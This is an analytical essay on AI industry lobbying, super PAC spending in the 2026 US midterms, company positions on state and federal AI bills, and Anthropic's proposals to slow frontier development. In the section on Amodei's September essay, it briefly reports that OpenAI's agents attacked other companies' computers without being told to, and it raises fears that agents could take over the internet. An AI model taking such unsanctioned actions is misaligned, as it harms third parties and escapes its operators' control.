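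Some signatories of the open letter that Kokotajlo and 12 others published in June 2024 also seem to have been afraid to speak. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. In 2026, most of the OpenAI staff who backed a statement the company endorsed signed it by name, including the company's head of safety. The 2024 letter criticised the signatories' employers, while the 2026 statement blamed competitive pressure. Staff may therefore be willing to speak about the dangers of AI in general but not about their own company's mistakes, which are often what a regulator most needs to hear about.

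Resignations over safety are hard to interpret because a researcher who can move to a competitor with a better reputation for safety need not sacrifice anything by leaving. Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI systems smarter than people, left in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety. Anthropic was then worth far less than OpenAI and is now worth about as much, so the move may well have made him richer. Nobody could have counted on such gains at the time, and there is no reason to doubt that Leike and Anthropic's founders were sincere.

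Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 at the age of 75 and did not join a competitor. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google. His resignation fits the prediction that people become more critical once they leave, though he also said Google had acted responsibly. Former employees who keep their shares are less free to criticize the company than Hinton's example suggests, because they can still lose money if their criticism succeeds.

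### Can selection explain both patterns?

Selection probably explains much of the difference between companies. Anthropic's founders advertised their concern about safety and hired people who shared it. Its staff could therefore sign at three times the rate of OpenAI's even if owning shares had made each of them somewhat less worried. To test whether owning shares changes employees' views, researchers would need to compare what the same employees think now with what they thought when they joined.

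Departures may have had the opposite effect at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left with some of the people most likely to have sided with a cautious board in 2023. Jan Leike and others followed in 2024.

But selection does not determine what people do after they join. Jakub Pachocki resigned from OpenAI within hours of Altman's dismissal and came back when Altman did. In 2026, as the company's chief scientist, he signed the statement asking for ways to slow AI development. These decisions are compatible, because someone can want Altman to run OpenAI and also want governments to be able to restrain every company, including OpenAI. They would also be compatible with a financial interest, since leaving and returning with Altman protected the company's value and signing the statement put no company at a disadvantage.

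The two groups differed most in what they were prepared to do. In 2023 more than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, which saved Altman's job within days. The 2026 signatories made a request to a government and threatened nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly replace several hundred of their researchers at once, so those researchers would have had the same leverage if they had refused to work on automated AI research until the tools existed. According to the superstakeholder argument, equity-paid staff will use that leverage to protect their company's value but not when safety would be expensive. So far, OpenAI's staff have acted this way. They may also have thought that a walkout would only give the lead to a less careful competitor, a reason that someone with no shares could accept.

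## What have AI companies and investors sought from lawmakers, and what has their money achieved?

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. OpenAI was also lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, which sets strict duties for systems it classes as high-risk. In a paper obtained by TIME magazine, the company had told EU officials that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not a high-risk system by itself. These positions are compatible, because a company can think that only more powerful models will need a licence. But OpenAI asked for strict rules when nobody had yet decided which models they would cover and resisted rules that might have covered a product it already sold, as a company that cared only about money would have done.

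### Positions on particular laws

A company's letter about a specific bill reveals more than its general calls for regulation, because the company can estimate what the bill would cost it. California's SB 1047 would have made companies that spent over $100 million training a model write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state could also have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill also by state senator Scott Wiener. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

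New York's RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores co-wrote, imposes similar duties and became law in December 2025. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice to show they comply with the AI Act. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

In the table, a dash means that the company did not campaign prominently on either side.

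| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Supported the final version | Lobbied to narrow it, then signed the code | Supports |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed | Criticised the draft, supported the final version | Signed the code | Opposed the ten-year ban, wants a federal standard |
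| Google | Opposed | Its trade groups opposed it | Its trade groups opposed it | Lobbied to narrow it, then signed the code with reservations | Supports |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once it had passed | Opposed through an industry alliance | Refused to sign the code | Supports |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | – | Supports |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed | Criticised | Supports |

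Preemption is where financial interest predicts positions best. One national law is cheaper to follow than many state laws, and five of the six companies want one. Anthropic objected that the ten-year ban would have blocked state laws without putting a federal standard in their place. The ban would have saved Anthropic money too, so its opposition does not fit a simple interest in lower costs, though it could fit an interest in rules that cost rivals more. (A federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would itself override some state laws.)

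OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to interpret because the bill combined testing, from which a leading developer may profit, with liability, which it has reason to oppose. OpenAI said the federal government should handle the matter. It supported the RAISE Act after Governor Kathy Hochul had brought the text close to SB 53, which OpenAI already had to obey, so it gave up very little by doing so. Anthropic also gave up little by endorsing SB 53, since it already published a safety framework.

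Meta was giving away its Llama models in 2024, and SB 1047 might have made it liable for harm that other people caused with modified copies. Laws about safety plans hardly reduce total spending on AI, which may be why Nvidia left the lobbying on them to others and lobbied hard over limits on selling its chips to China.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which criticized SB 53, says it defends "Little Tech", meaning start-ups. But the law's main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they affect very few start-ups. The firm may have feared that later laws would lower the threshold. It also owns part of OpenAI, which SB 53 covers, and that stake explains its criticism more directly than concern for start-ups does.

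The industry's largest gains may have come from changes to these bills. SB 53 does not require outside audits or a shutdown mechanism, and Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. As well as companies, SB 1047's opponents included Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress and some academics. Newsom said the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. It is impossible to tell from the veto alone how much the lobbying contributed.

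Public lobbying records give only a partial picture of what AI companies seek from lawmakers. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, with industry hiring 85 percent of them. According to the companies' federal filings, OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024 on lobbying across all issues, including AI. The filings list the bills that lobbyists discussed, but not which side they took or how much the company spent on each bill. A company could therefore praise a bill in public while paying lobbyists to weaken it, and outsiders would find out only if somebody obtained documents showing this.

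### How experts think companies exert influence

Wei and colleagues tried to fill this gap by interviewing 17 people who had seen the lobbying firsthand, mostly congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, and interviewees were promised anonymity. Each was shown a table of ways an industry can influence policy and chose the ones they thought mattered most for AI.

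| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which issues policymakers take up) | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy (taking part directly in policymaking) | 13 |
| Academic capture (influencing the researchers whom policymakers consult) | 10 |
| Information management (controlling what policymakers learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status (benefiting from policymakers' respect for the industry) | 7 |
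| Media capture (influencing news coverage) | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that keep out competitors. Their examples included shifting duties from a model's developers to the businesses that use it. In the EU, companies had pressed for a broad exemption for open-source models and for a higher computing-power threshold that would classify fewer models as advanced. But most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

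The counts show how many people named each channel, not how well it works. Fifteen interviewees may have seen companies try to set the agenda without knowing whether they changed it. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, although those employees would know best what their companies had tried. They argue that once a study reaches this size, further interviews often reveal no new themes. That is a good reason to trust the range of channels, but with 17 interviews, chance could easily explain why ten people named academic capture and only seven named the media. The six channels do not include political donations, and the first large AI super PAC appeared 18 months after the interviews.

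### Comments on the US AI Action Plan

Companies also tell governments what they want through public consultations. In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received 10,068. In the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the comments closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify all of them. Technology companies and venture capital firms generally asked for American leadership, light regulation and federal preemption. Universities, advocacy groups and others in what the paper calls civil society cared more about accountability, civil liberties and preventing harm, and were mostly open to rules to reduce risks.

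In their comments, long-established suppliers of business technology often stressed responsible use, while frontier developers, internet platforms and venture capital firms tended to stress speed. This roughly fits their interests, because a company that sells to cautious corporate customers benefits when those customers trust AI. Anthropic was an exception among the developers in arguing for safety.

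In the larger analysis, the instructions to Gemini classed trade associations, banks and government bodies as civil society, so a lobby group for chipmakers counted on the same side as a civil-rights organisation. This probably made industry and civil society look more alike than they were. The researchers also discarded 485 comments that offered no usable advice, including one that called AI a "huckster scam", which will have removed some of the most hostile opinions. Gemini and an OpenAI model classified a respondent's general outlook differently in about 15 percent of cases. Carvão's biography discloses that he is a venture capital investor and a former executive of IBM, which submitted one of the 45 comments.

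People and companies chose whether to comment, so the comments can't be a representative snapshot of American opinion, although the paper describes them as one. They are good evidence of what companies asked for. The final plan, published in July 2025, directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, which was close to what the industry wanted. But the president's order commissioning the plan had already called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so the companies may have been asking for something the administration intended to do anyway.

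### The super PACs

By then, investors were preparing to influence congressional elections. A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Federal filings show that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The network wants light regulation and a single national standard. The industry argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China (Stan,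 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

The donation could make financial sense even with a modest effect on legislation. With a stake of nearly $30 billion, Brockman would lose about $300 million from a law that cut OpenAI's value by 1 percent, so spending $25 million would be worthwhile if it made such a law about 8 percentage points less likely. At the company's latest valuation, the same law would cost all of OpenAI's owners together $12.5 billion, so a reduction of only 0.2 percentage points would justify the donation for them.

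But OpenAI's staff, many of whom own shares, objected to the donations. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million because of the backlash. This is evidence against the argument that staff paid in equity use their leverage only to protect their company's value, unless they thought the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had helped found the network. The company could thus support the final RAISE Act while its president paid for a campaign against one of the law's authors.

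Meta concentrated on the states, where legislators were writing the laws that worried it. In 2025 it set up one committee for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company had prepared to spend $65 million on state races. By August, super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate were spending on state elections, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). Spending totals for congressional races do not include this money.

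Public First is the main rival network and campaigns for stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money must not be spent on elections. This condition may limit election spending less than it seems to, because a group that receives millions for public education can spend more of its other income on campaigns.

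AI groups that favour regulation outspent those that favour a light touch, at least in races for Congress. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million of spending by AI super PACs on 68 seats in Congress, of which $50.2 million benefited Democrats and $28.8 million Republicans. Gage, using a different tracker, gives a total of $72.3 million, of which groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million and groups that favour a light touch spent $27.9 million. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found a similar figure of just over $29 million for the light-touch groups.

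### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks spent the most on the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in which Bores was a candidate. Sledge found that they had spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Sataua puts Leading the Future's spending against him at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, a total slightly above Sledge's figure. Outside spending by all groups passed $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

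Bores, who wrote a law that Leading the Future disliked, came second to Micah Lasher, but his defeat is poor evidence that the group's money was responsible. Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one. Some of the advertisements against him were not about AI regulation and instead attacked his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the US immigration authorities. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and Hashim and Irwin note that he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Even if the money decided the race, the result was a congressman who wants much of what Bores wanted.

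The campaign also made Bores and his law better known. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

### The retreat before November

After June, Leading the Future largely avoided close contests. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that the network had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) puts the final figure at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated that all AI super PACs together had put just 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

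They had good reason to be careful. Rouhandeh cites a September poll in which more than 75 percent of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI, and reports that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres. An advertisement that helps a candidate also lets their opponent point out who paid for it. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted giving to it. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

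Hashim and Irwin put the network's remaining reserves in October at over $20 million, while Sledge's analysis gave $34 million across the network, perhaps because it covered more committees. Bot Mutiny also reports that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that one watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules. If so, the public figures don't fully show where the money went.

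### The November results

Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans on 3 November. Gage's guide and Sataua's tally of the closest races give the following results for the main groups.

| Group | What it spent money on | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Candidates likely to favour light regulation | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, won in Florida |
| Public First | Candidates of both parties who favour safeguards | All four Democrats won, one of five Republicans won |
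| Tomorrow Together | Defeating candidates it considered too close to the AI industry | All six targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Defeating candidates, including some backed by Leading the Future | All five targets lost |

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million on her, by Sataua's count. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent. Gage writes that the network lost every competitive general-election race it entered, but this depends on what counts as competitive. In Florida's 25th district, the network spent about $260,000 on the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won by 5 points, a margin similar to South Carolina's. Public First spent more than three times as much on his opponent.

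Each side described the night in its own favour. Public First called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and its co-founder Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and pointed to 2028. The Guardrails Alliance, which raises money from AI workers and teachers' unions, said it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic".

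Public First's own record is the best reason to doubt these claims. Its network had the same donors and cause in every race, yet all four of the Democrats it backed on Gage's list won and four of the five Republicans lost. If its money had decided these races, the two parties' candidates should have done about equally well. Most of the candidates whom Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance opposed were Republicans, who would probably have done badly anyway because of a national swing towards Democrats. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom the Guardrails Alliance opposed, is the exception, since the swing cannot explain why he lost. Both groups also count Jon Husted's defeat in Ohio, so their 11 successes involved only ten people.

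In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and local voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, and say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results for Congress. They are cautious even though their newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, which had good reason to claim a victory.

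White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the next morning. The PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures are weak evidence about AI money alone, because cryptocurrency groups had spent $64 million in Ohio alone. Of the other three results, White classed one as mixed and two as wins. One of the wins was Manny Rutinel's in Colorado, but Public First had supported him, and Leading the Future probably did not welcome his victory.

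### Why win rates mislead

A political committee can have a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Suppose it gives $100,000 each to 80 candidates in safe seats, who all win, and $2 million each to 20 candidates in close races, who all lose. It has backed the winner in 80 percent of its races but spent 83 percent of its money on losing candidates.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, came close to this pattern. Its spokesman claimed that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. For cryptocurrency and AI groups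 combined, safe bets made up 61 percent of the races but only 18 percent of the money.

A low win rate can also mislead. Committees spend most where they expect a close result, and a candidate who loses by 4 points might have lost by 8 without the spending. To estimate the effect of the money, researchers would need to compare these candidates with similar ones who received none, or check whether polls moved after the advertisements began. Even then, a small effect would be hard to detect in a year when one party gains so many seats.

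Spending on safe seats may also benefit donors. White thinks committees use it to buy or reward loyalty. In 2026, for example, cryptocurrency groups spent about $1 million apiece on three Democratic incumbents in safe or likely seats, all of whom had voted for the industry's two main bills. A re-elected legislator who remembers a donor's help may be more useful to that donor than a new member who narrowly won.

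### Influence through fear

Spending can also change a legislator's vote without changing the result of any election. Suppose a legislator thinks that voting for an AI bill would raise the chance of an $8 million campaign against them by 10 percentage points, and that such a campaign would have a one-in-five chance of unseating them. Voting for the bill then lowers their chance of keeping their seat by 2 points. If they don't care much about AI, that may be enough to make them vote against the bill, even though the committee has spent nothing against them. The $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores works out to about $15,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress, any of whom might have taken it as a warning.

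This was Fairshake's strategy. In 2024 it took credit for the defeat of Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator critical of cryptocurrency. Brian Armstrong, who runs the exchange Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career". Such a threat works only while legislators believe it. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White concludes that legislators now have much less reason to be afraid.

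Influence of this kind is hard to measure because bills that legislators are afraid to introduce leave no record. Researchers could look for it by comparing legislators who face difficult primaries with those about to retire. If fear matters, the first group should have become less willing to sponsor AI bills after the campaign against Bores, with no change in the second.

So far, there are few signs that fear has silenced supporters of regulation. Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before the election and won a Senate seat in Michigan, although a conservative group that favours AI had spent about $1 million supporting his opponent. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. It may have hoped to gain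 influence with him, but a network that wanted to frighten legislators away from such bills would be unlikely to support one of their sponsors.

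## When an AI company asks to be regulated or slowed down, whose interest does it serve?

Leading the Future's donors own stakes in AI companies and want light regulation, so their position matches their financial interest. Anthropic's position is harder to explain. The company gave $40 million to an opposing group, and in 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law that would let the US government block his own company's models. He then called on the industry to slow down.

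### What Anthropic asked for

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws such as SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, were no longer enough. He thought stricter laws would have done little good in 2023 or 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Since then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that an AI model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure with cyberattacks. He compared advanced models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers.

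Under his proposal, an outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

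Amodei went further on 12 September, in an essay named after the July staff statement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' computers without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

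- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier developer gives outsiders, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- **Democratic coordination:** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models.
- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

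Anthropic committed only to the first step and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. His position was still a large change from January, when he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would carry on developing AI.

### Who agreed, and what investors thought

Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not, and neither did President Trump, who blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

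On 29 September, Trump and six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although his administration arranged a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

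Apart from the president, these people took roughly the positions you would expect from their financial interests. The developers endorsed a limit that would bind all of them, while the head of a company that sells chips to all of them opposed it.

Shares in AI and chip companies fell on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay. If the essay caused the fall, investors thought a slowdown had become more likely and would reduce those companies' profits. How likely they thought it was cannot be worked out from the size of the fall, because a 3 percent drop could mean a 10 percent chance of a slowdown that cuts a company's value by 30 percent, or a 30 percent chance of one that cuts it by 10 percent. The fall is also weak evidence of what Anthropic stood to gain, because its shares were not yet listed and a slowdown could hurt chipmakers while leaving the leading developer better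 off.

### Four explanations

Amodei may simply be alarmed. He was working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before he had an AI company to promote. A public incident at a competitor and a speed-up that several companies had described changed his mind in 2026. He was also under pressure from people who knew the industry well. A few days before the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left AI and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

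Critics who suspect regulatory capture can point out that Anthropic asked governments to make its competitors do what it was already doing, which is an easy way to raise rivals' costs. But a threshold based on computing power would exempt most small companies, and Google and Meta can afford embedded evaluators at least as easily as Anthropic can.

A limit on speed would be worth much more to a leading company than the cost of testing. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow it down. If every developer improves at the same limited rate, the leading company keeps its lead. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf mainly objected to letting the industry police itself, an objection that would hold even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

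Warnings can also be good marketing, because a company that says its next product might be able to take over the internet is telling investors that the product is powerful. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Quartz had already called Amodei's January essay "a positioning statement". Anthropic's record-breaking listing came about ten weeks after the September essay.

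But the same warnings give investors reasons to stay away, because a dangerous product attracts lawsuits and regulators. A company that only wanted a high share price could have praised its models' abilities without warning of disaster. Anthropic called for slower progress just before asking investors to fund fast growth, which was an odd way to attract them unless it expected them not to take the call seriously.

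The last explanation is that the race to train new models has become too expensive. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best way to attract investors. Suppose two developers each earn 50 a year from the same market and spend 30 of it on training new models, which leaves each with 20. If both agree to train half as often, and their customers have nowhere else to go, each spends 15 and has 35 left. Neither could save this money alone, because customers would move to the company with the newer model.

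Anthropic's savings would be smaller than this suggests, because it presumably has to pay for much of the computing power it has already ordered whether or not it trains new models. It could still use the spare capacity to serve more customers. A company with this motive would ask for a joint limit and avoid slowing down alone. A frightened company would do the same if it thought slowing down alone was useless.

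### The speeches and the draft bill

Amodei's essays can be compared with a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Politico published the bill on 16 October. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describe its main terms.

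| | Amodei's essays | The draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control |
| Who decides | The government, with protection against political favouritism | The government, if it can convince a court |
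| Who tests | A government agency, or private organisations that it authorises and inspects | Private evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no licence, and whom the developers may pay |
| State laws | States should be free to go further in most areas (November) | Overrides some of them |
| Pace of development | Limits on speed (September) | No limits |

The word "imminent" could make the power to block a model almost useless. Suppose evaluators thought a model had a 2 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage sometime in the next year. The expected loss would be $10 billion, ten times the bill's threshold, but a court might well refuse to call the danger imminent. The draft also dropped automated AI research from the list of dangers, so the government could not have blocked a model on that ground alone, even though Amodei's main reason for slowing down in September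 was that AI had started to improve itself.

Some of the terms have explanations other than self-interest. California's SB 53 uses similar thresholds, though to determine what companies must plan for rather than when the state can stop them. Going to court is one way to provide the protection against political favouritism that Amodei had asked for in June. The developers' payments to evaluators could not depend on the results, and an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. But even with a fixed fee, an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the developer, much like the consultant who revised his conclusions for Philip Morris.

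Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's version much weaker. He argued that it might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have outweighed its safety concerns.

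Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had asked what the June proposals would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because the company was still working out whether the ideas in the September essay could be turned into law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that a company that offers legislators a template shows what it would settle for.

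Cimino's reply explains why the draft had no speed limit, but not why it was weaker than the June essay it was supposed to translate. Most of the differences would have saved Anthropic money or trouble. They would have saved its competitors just as much, so the draft fits poorly with the charge that Anthropic wants strict rules to keep others out. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried instead that companies would obtain weak rules, and the draft fits that worry better.

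After the leak, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to change it. On 30 November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He added that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A purely selfish market leader would probably oppose liability. However, Amodei was defending liability that companies already face, and he was again writing an essay. A revised bill containing these terms would be stronger evidence.

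### Could Anthropic slow down alone?

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, responded to the September appeal by saying that the companies were free to slow down on their own. This is a fair challenge, because someone who believes their product may cause a catastrophe does not usually need a law before they stop making it.

In a June essay, Anthropic's research institute argued that a company that paused alone "would change who the front-runner is", but the race would continue, perhaps with someone less careful in the lead. The institute expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a purely selfish company that saw a high risk would take the same position.

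The answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for existing. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which a leading company adopts a responsible practice and its competitors feel obliged to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. If competitors respond this readily to Anthropic's example, slowing down alone should have some effect too. Amodei could reply that copying a safety test requires little sacrifice from a competitor, whereas copying a delay means giving up the chance to take the lead. That is a good reason to expect fewer competitors to follow, but some still might.

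Sacks's challenge is also weaker when the step is stopping altogether, since that might well give OpenAI the lead. But a company that is ahead can wait a few weeks and still be ahead, so competition does not explain refusing such a short delay.

### What antitrust law allows

If slowing down alone achieves little, developers could agree to pause together. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why their lawyers might advise against it. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal in itself, whatever the reasons for it, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop producing new models.

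The danger depends on how the companies arrange the pause. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop working on it, and that others should then stop working on similar models until the problem is solved. Felstead considers three versions:

- If each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
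- If the companies sign a contract with one another, a court could condemn it without hearing their reasons.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when they must pause, they have a better defence, though one company's failed test would still restrict what its competitors produce.

A pause is more likely to hold if the companies promise to notify one another, submit to checks and accept penalties for cheating, but each promise also helps a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

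Arguing that the pause protects the public may not help. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding was necessary because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders. Even so, companies could face years of litigation, claims for triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

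The law is strict because courts cannot easily tell a safety agreement from the cost-saving one in the example of the two developers. The same contract could protect the public and raise profits. Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop when their models reach certain dangerous abilities, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Such a statute would also take the choice of pace away from the companies that profit from it, as Karpf wanted.

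Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. That problem is real, so asking for a law is not merely an excuse for delay. But antitrust law does not limit what Anthropic does alone.

### What Anthropic has done without a law

In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices from the inside. The following month, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Disclosing such a finding could make a company look less cautious, but it could also impress investors.

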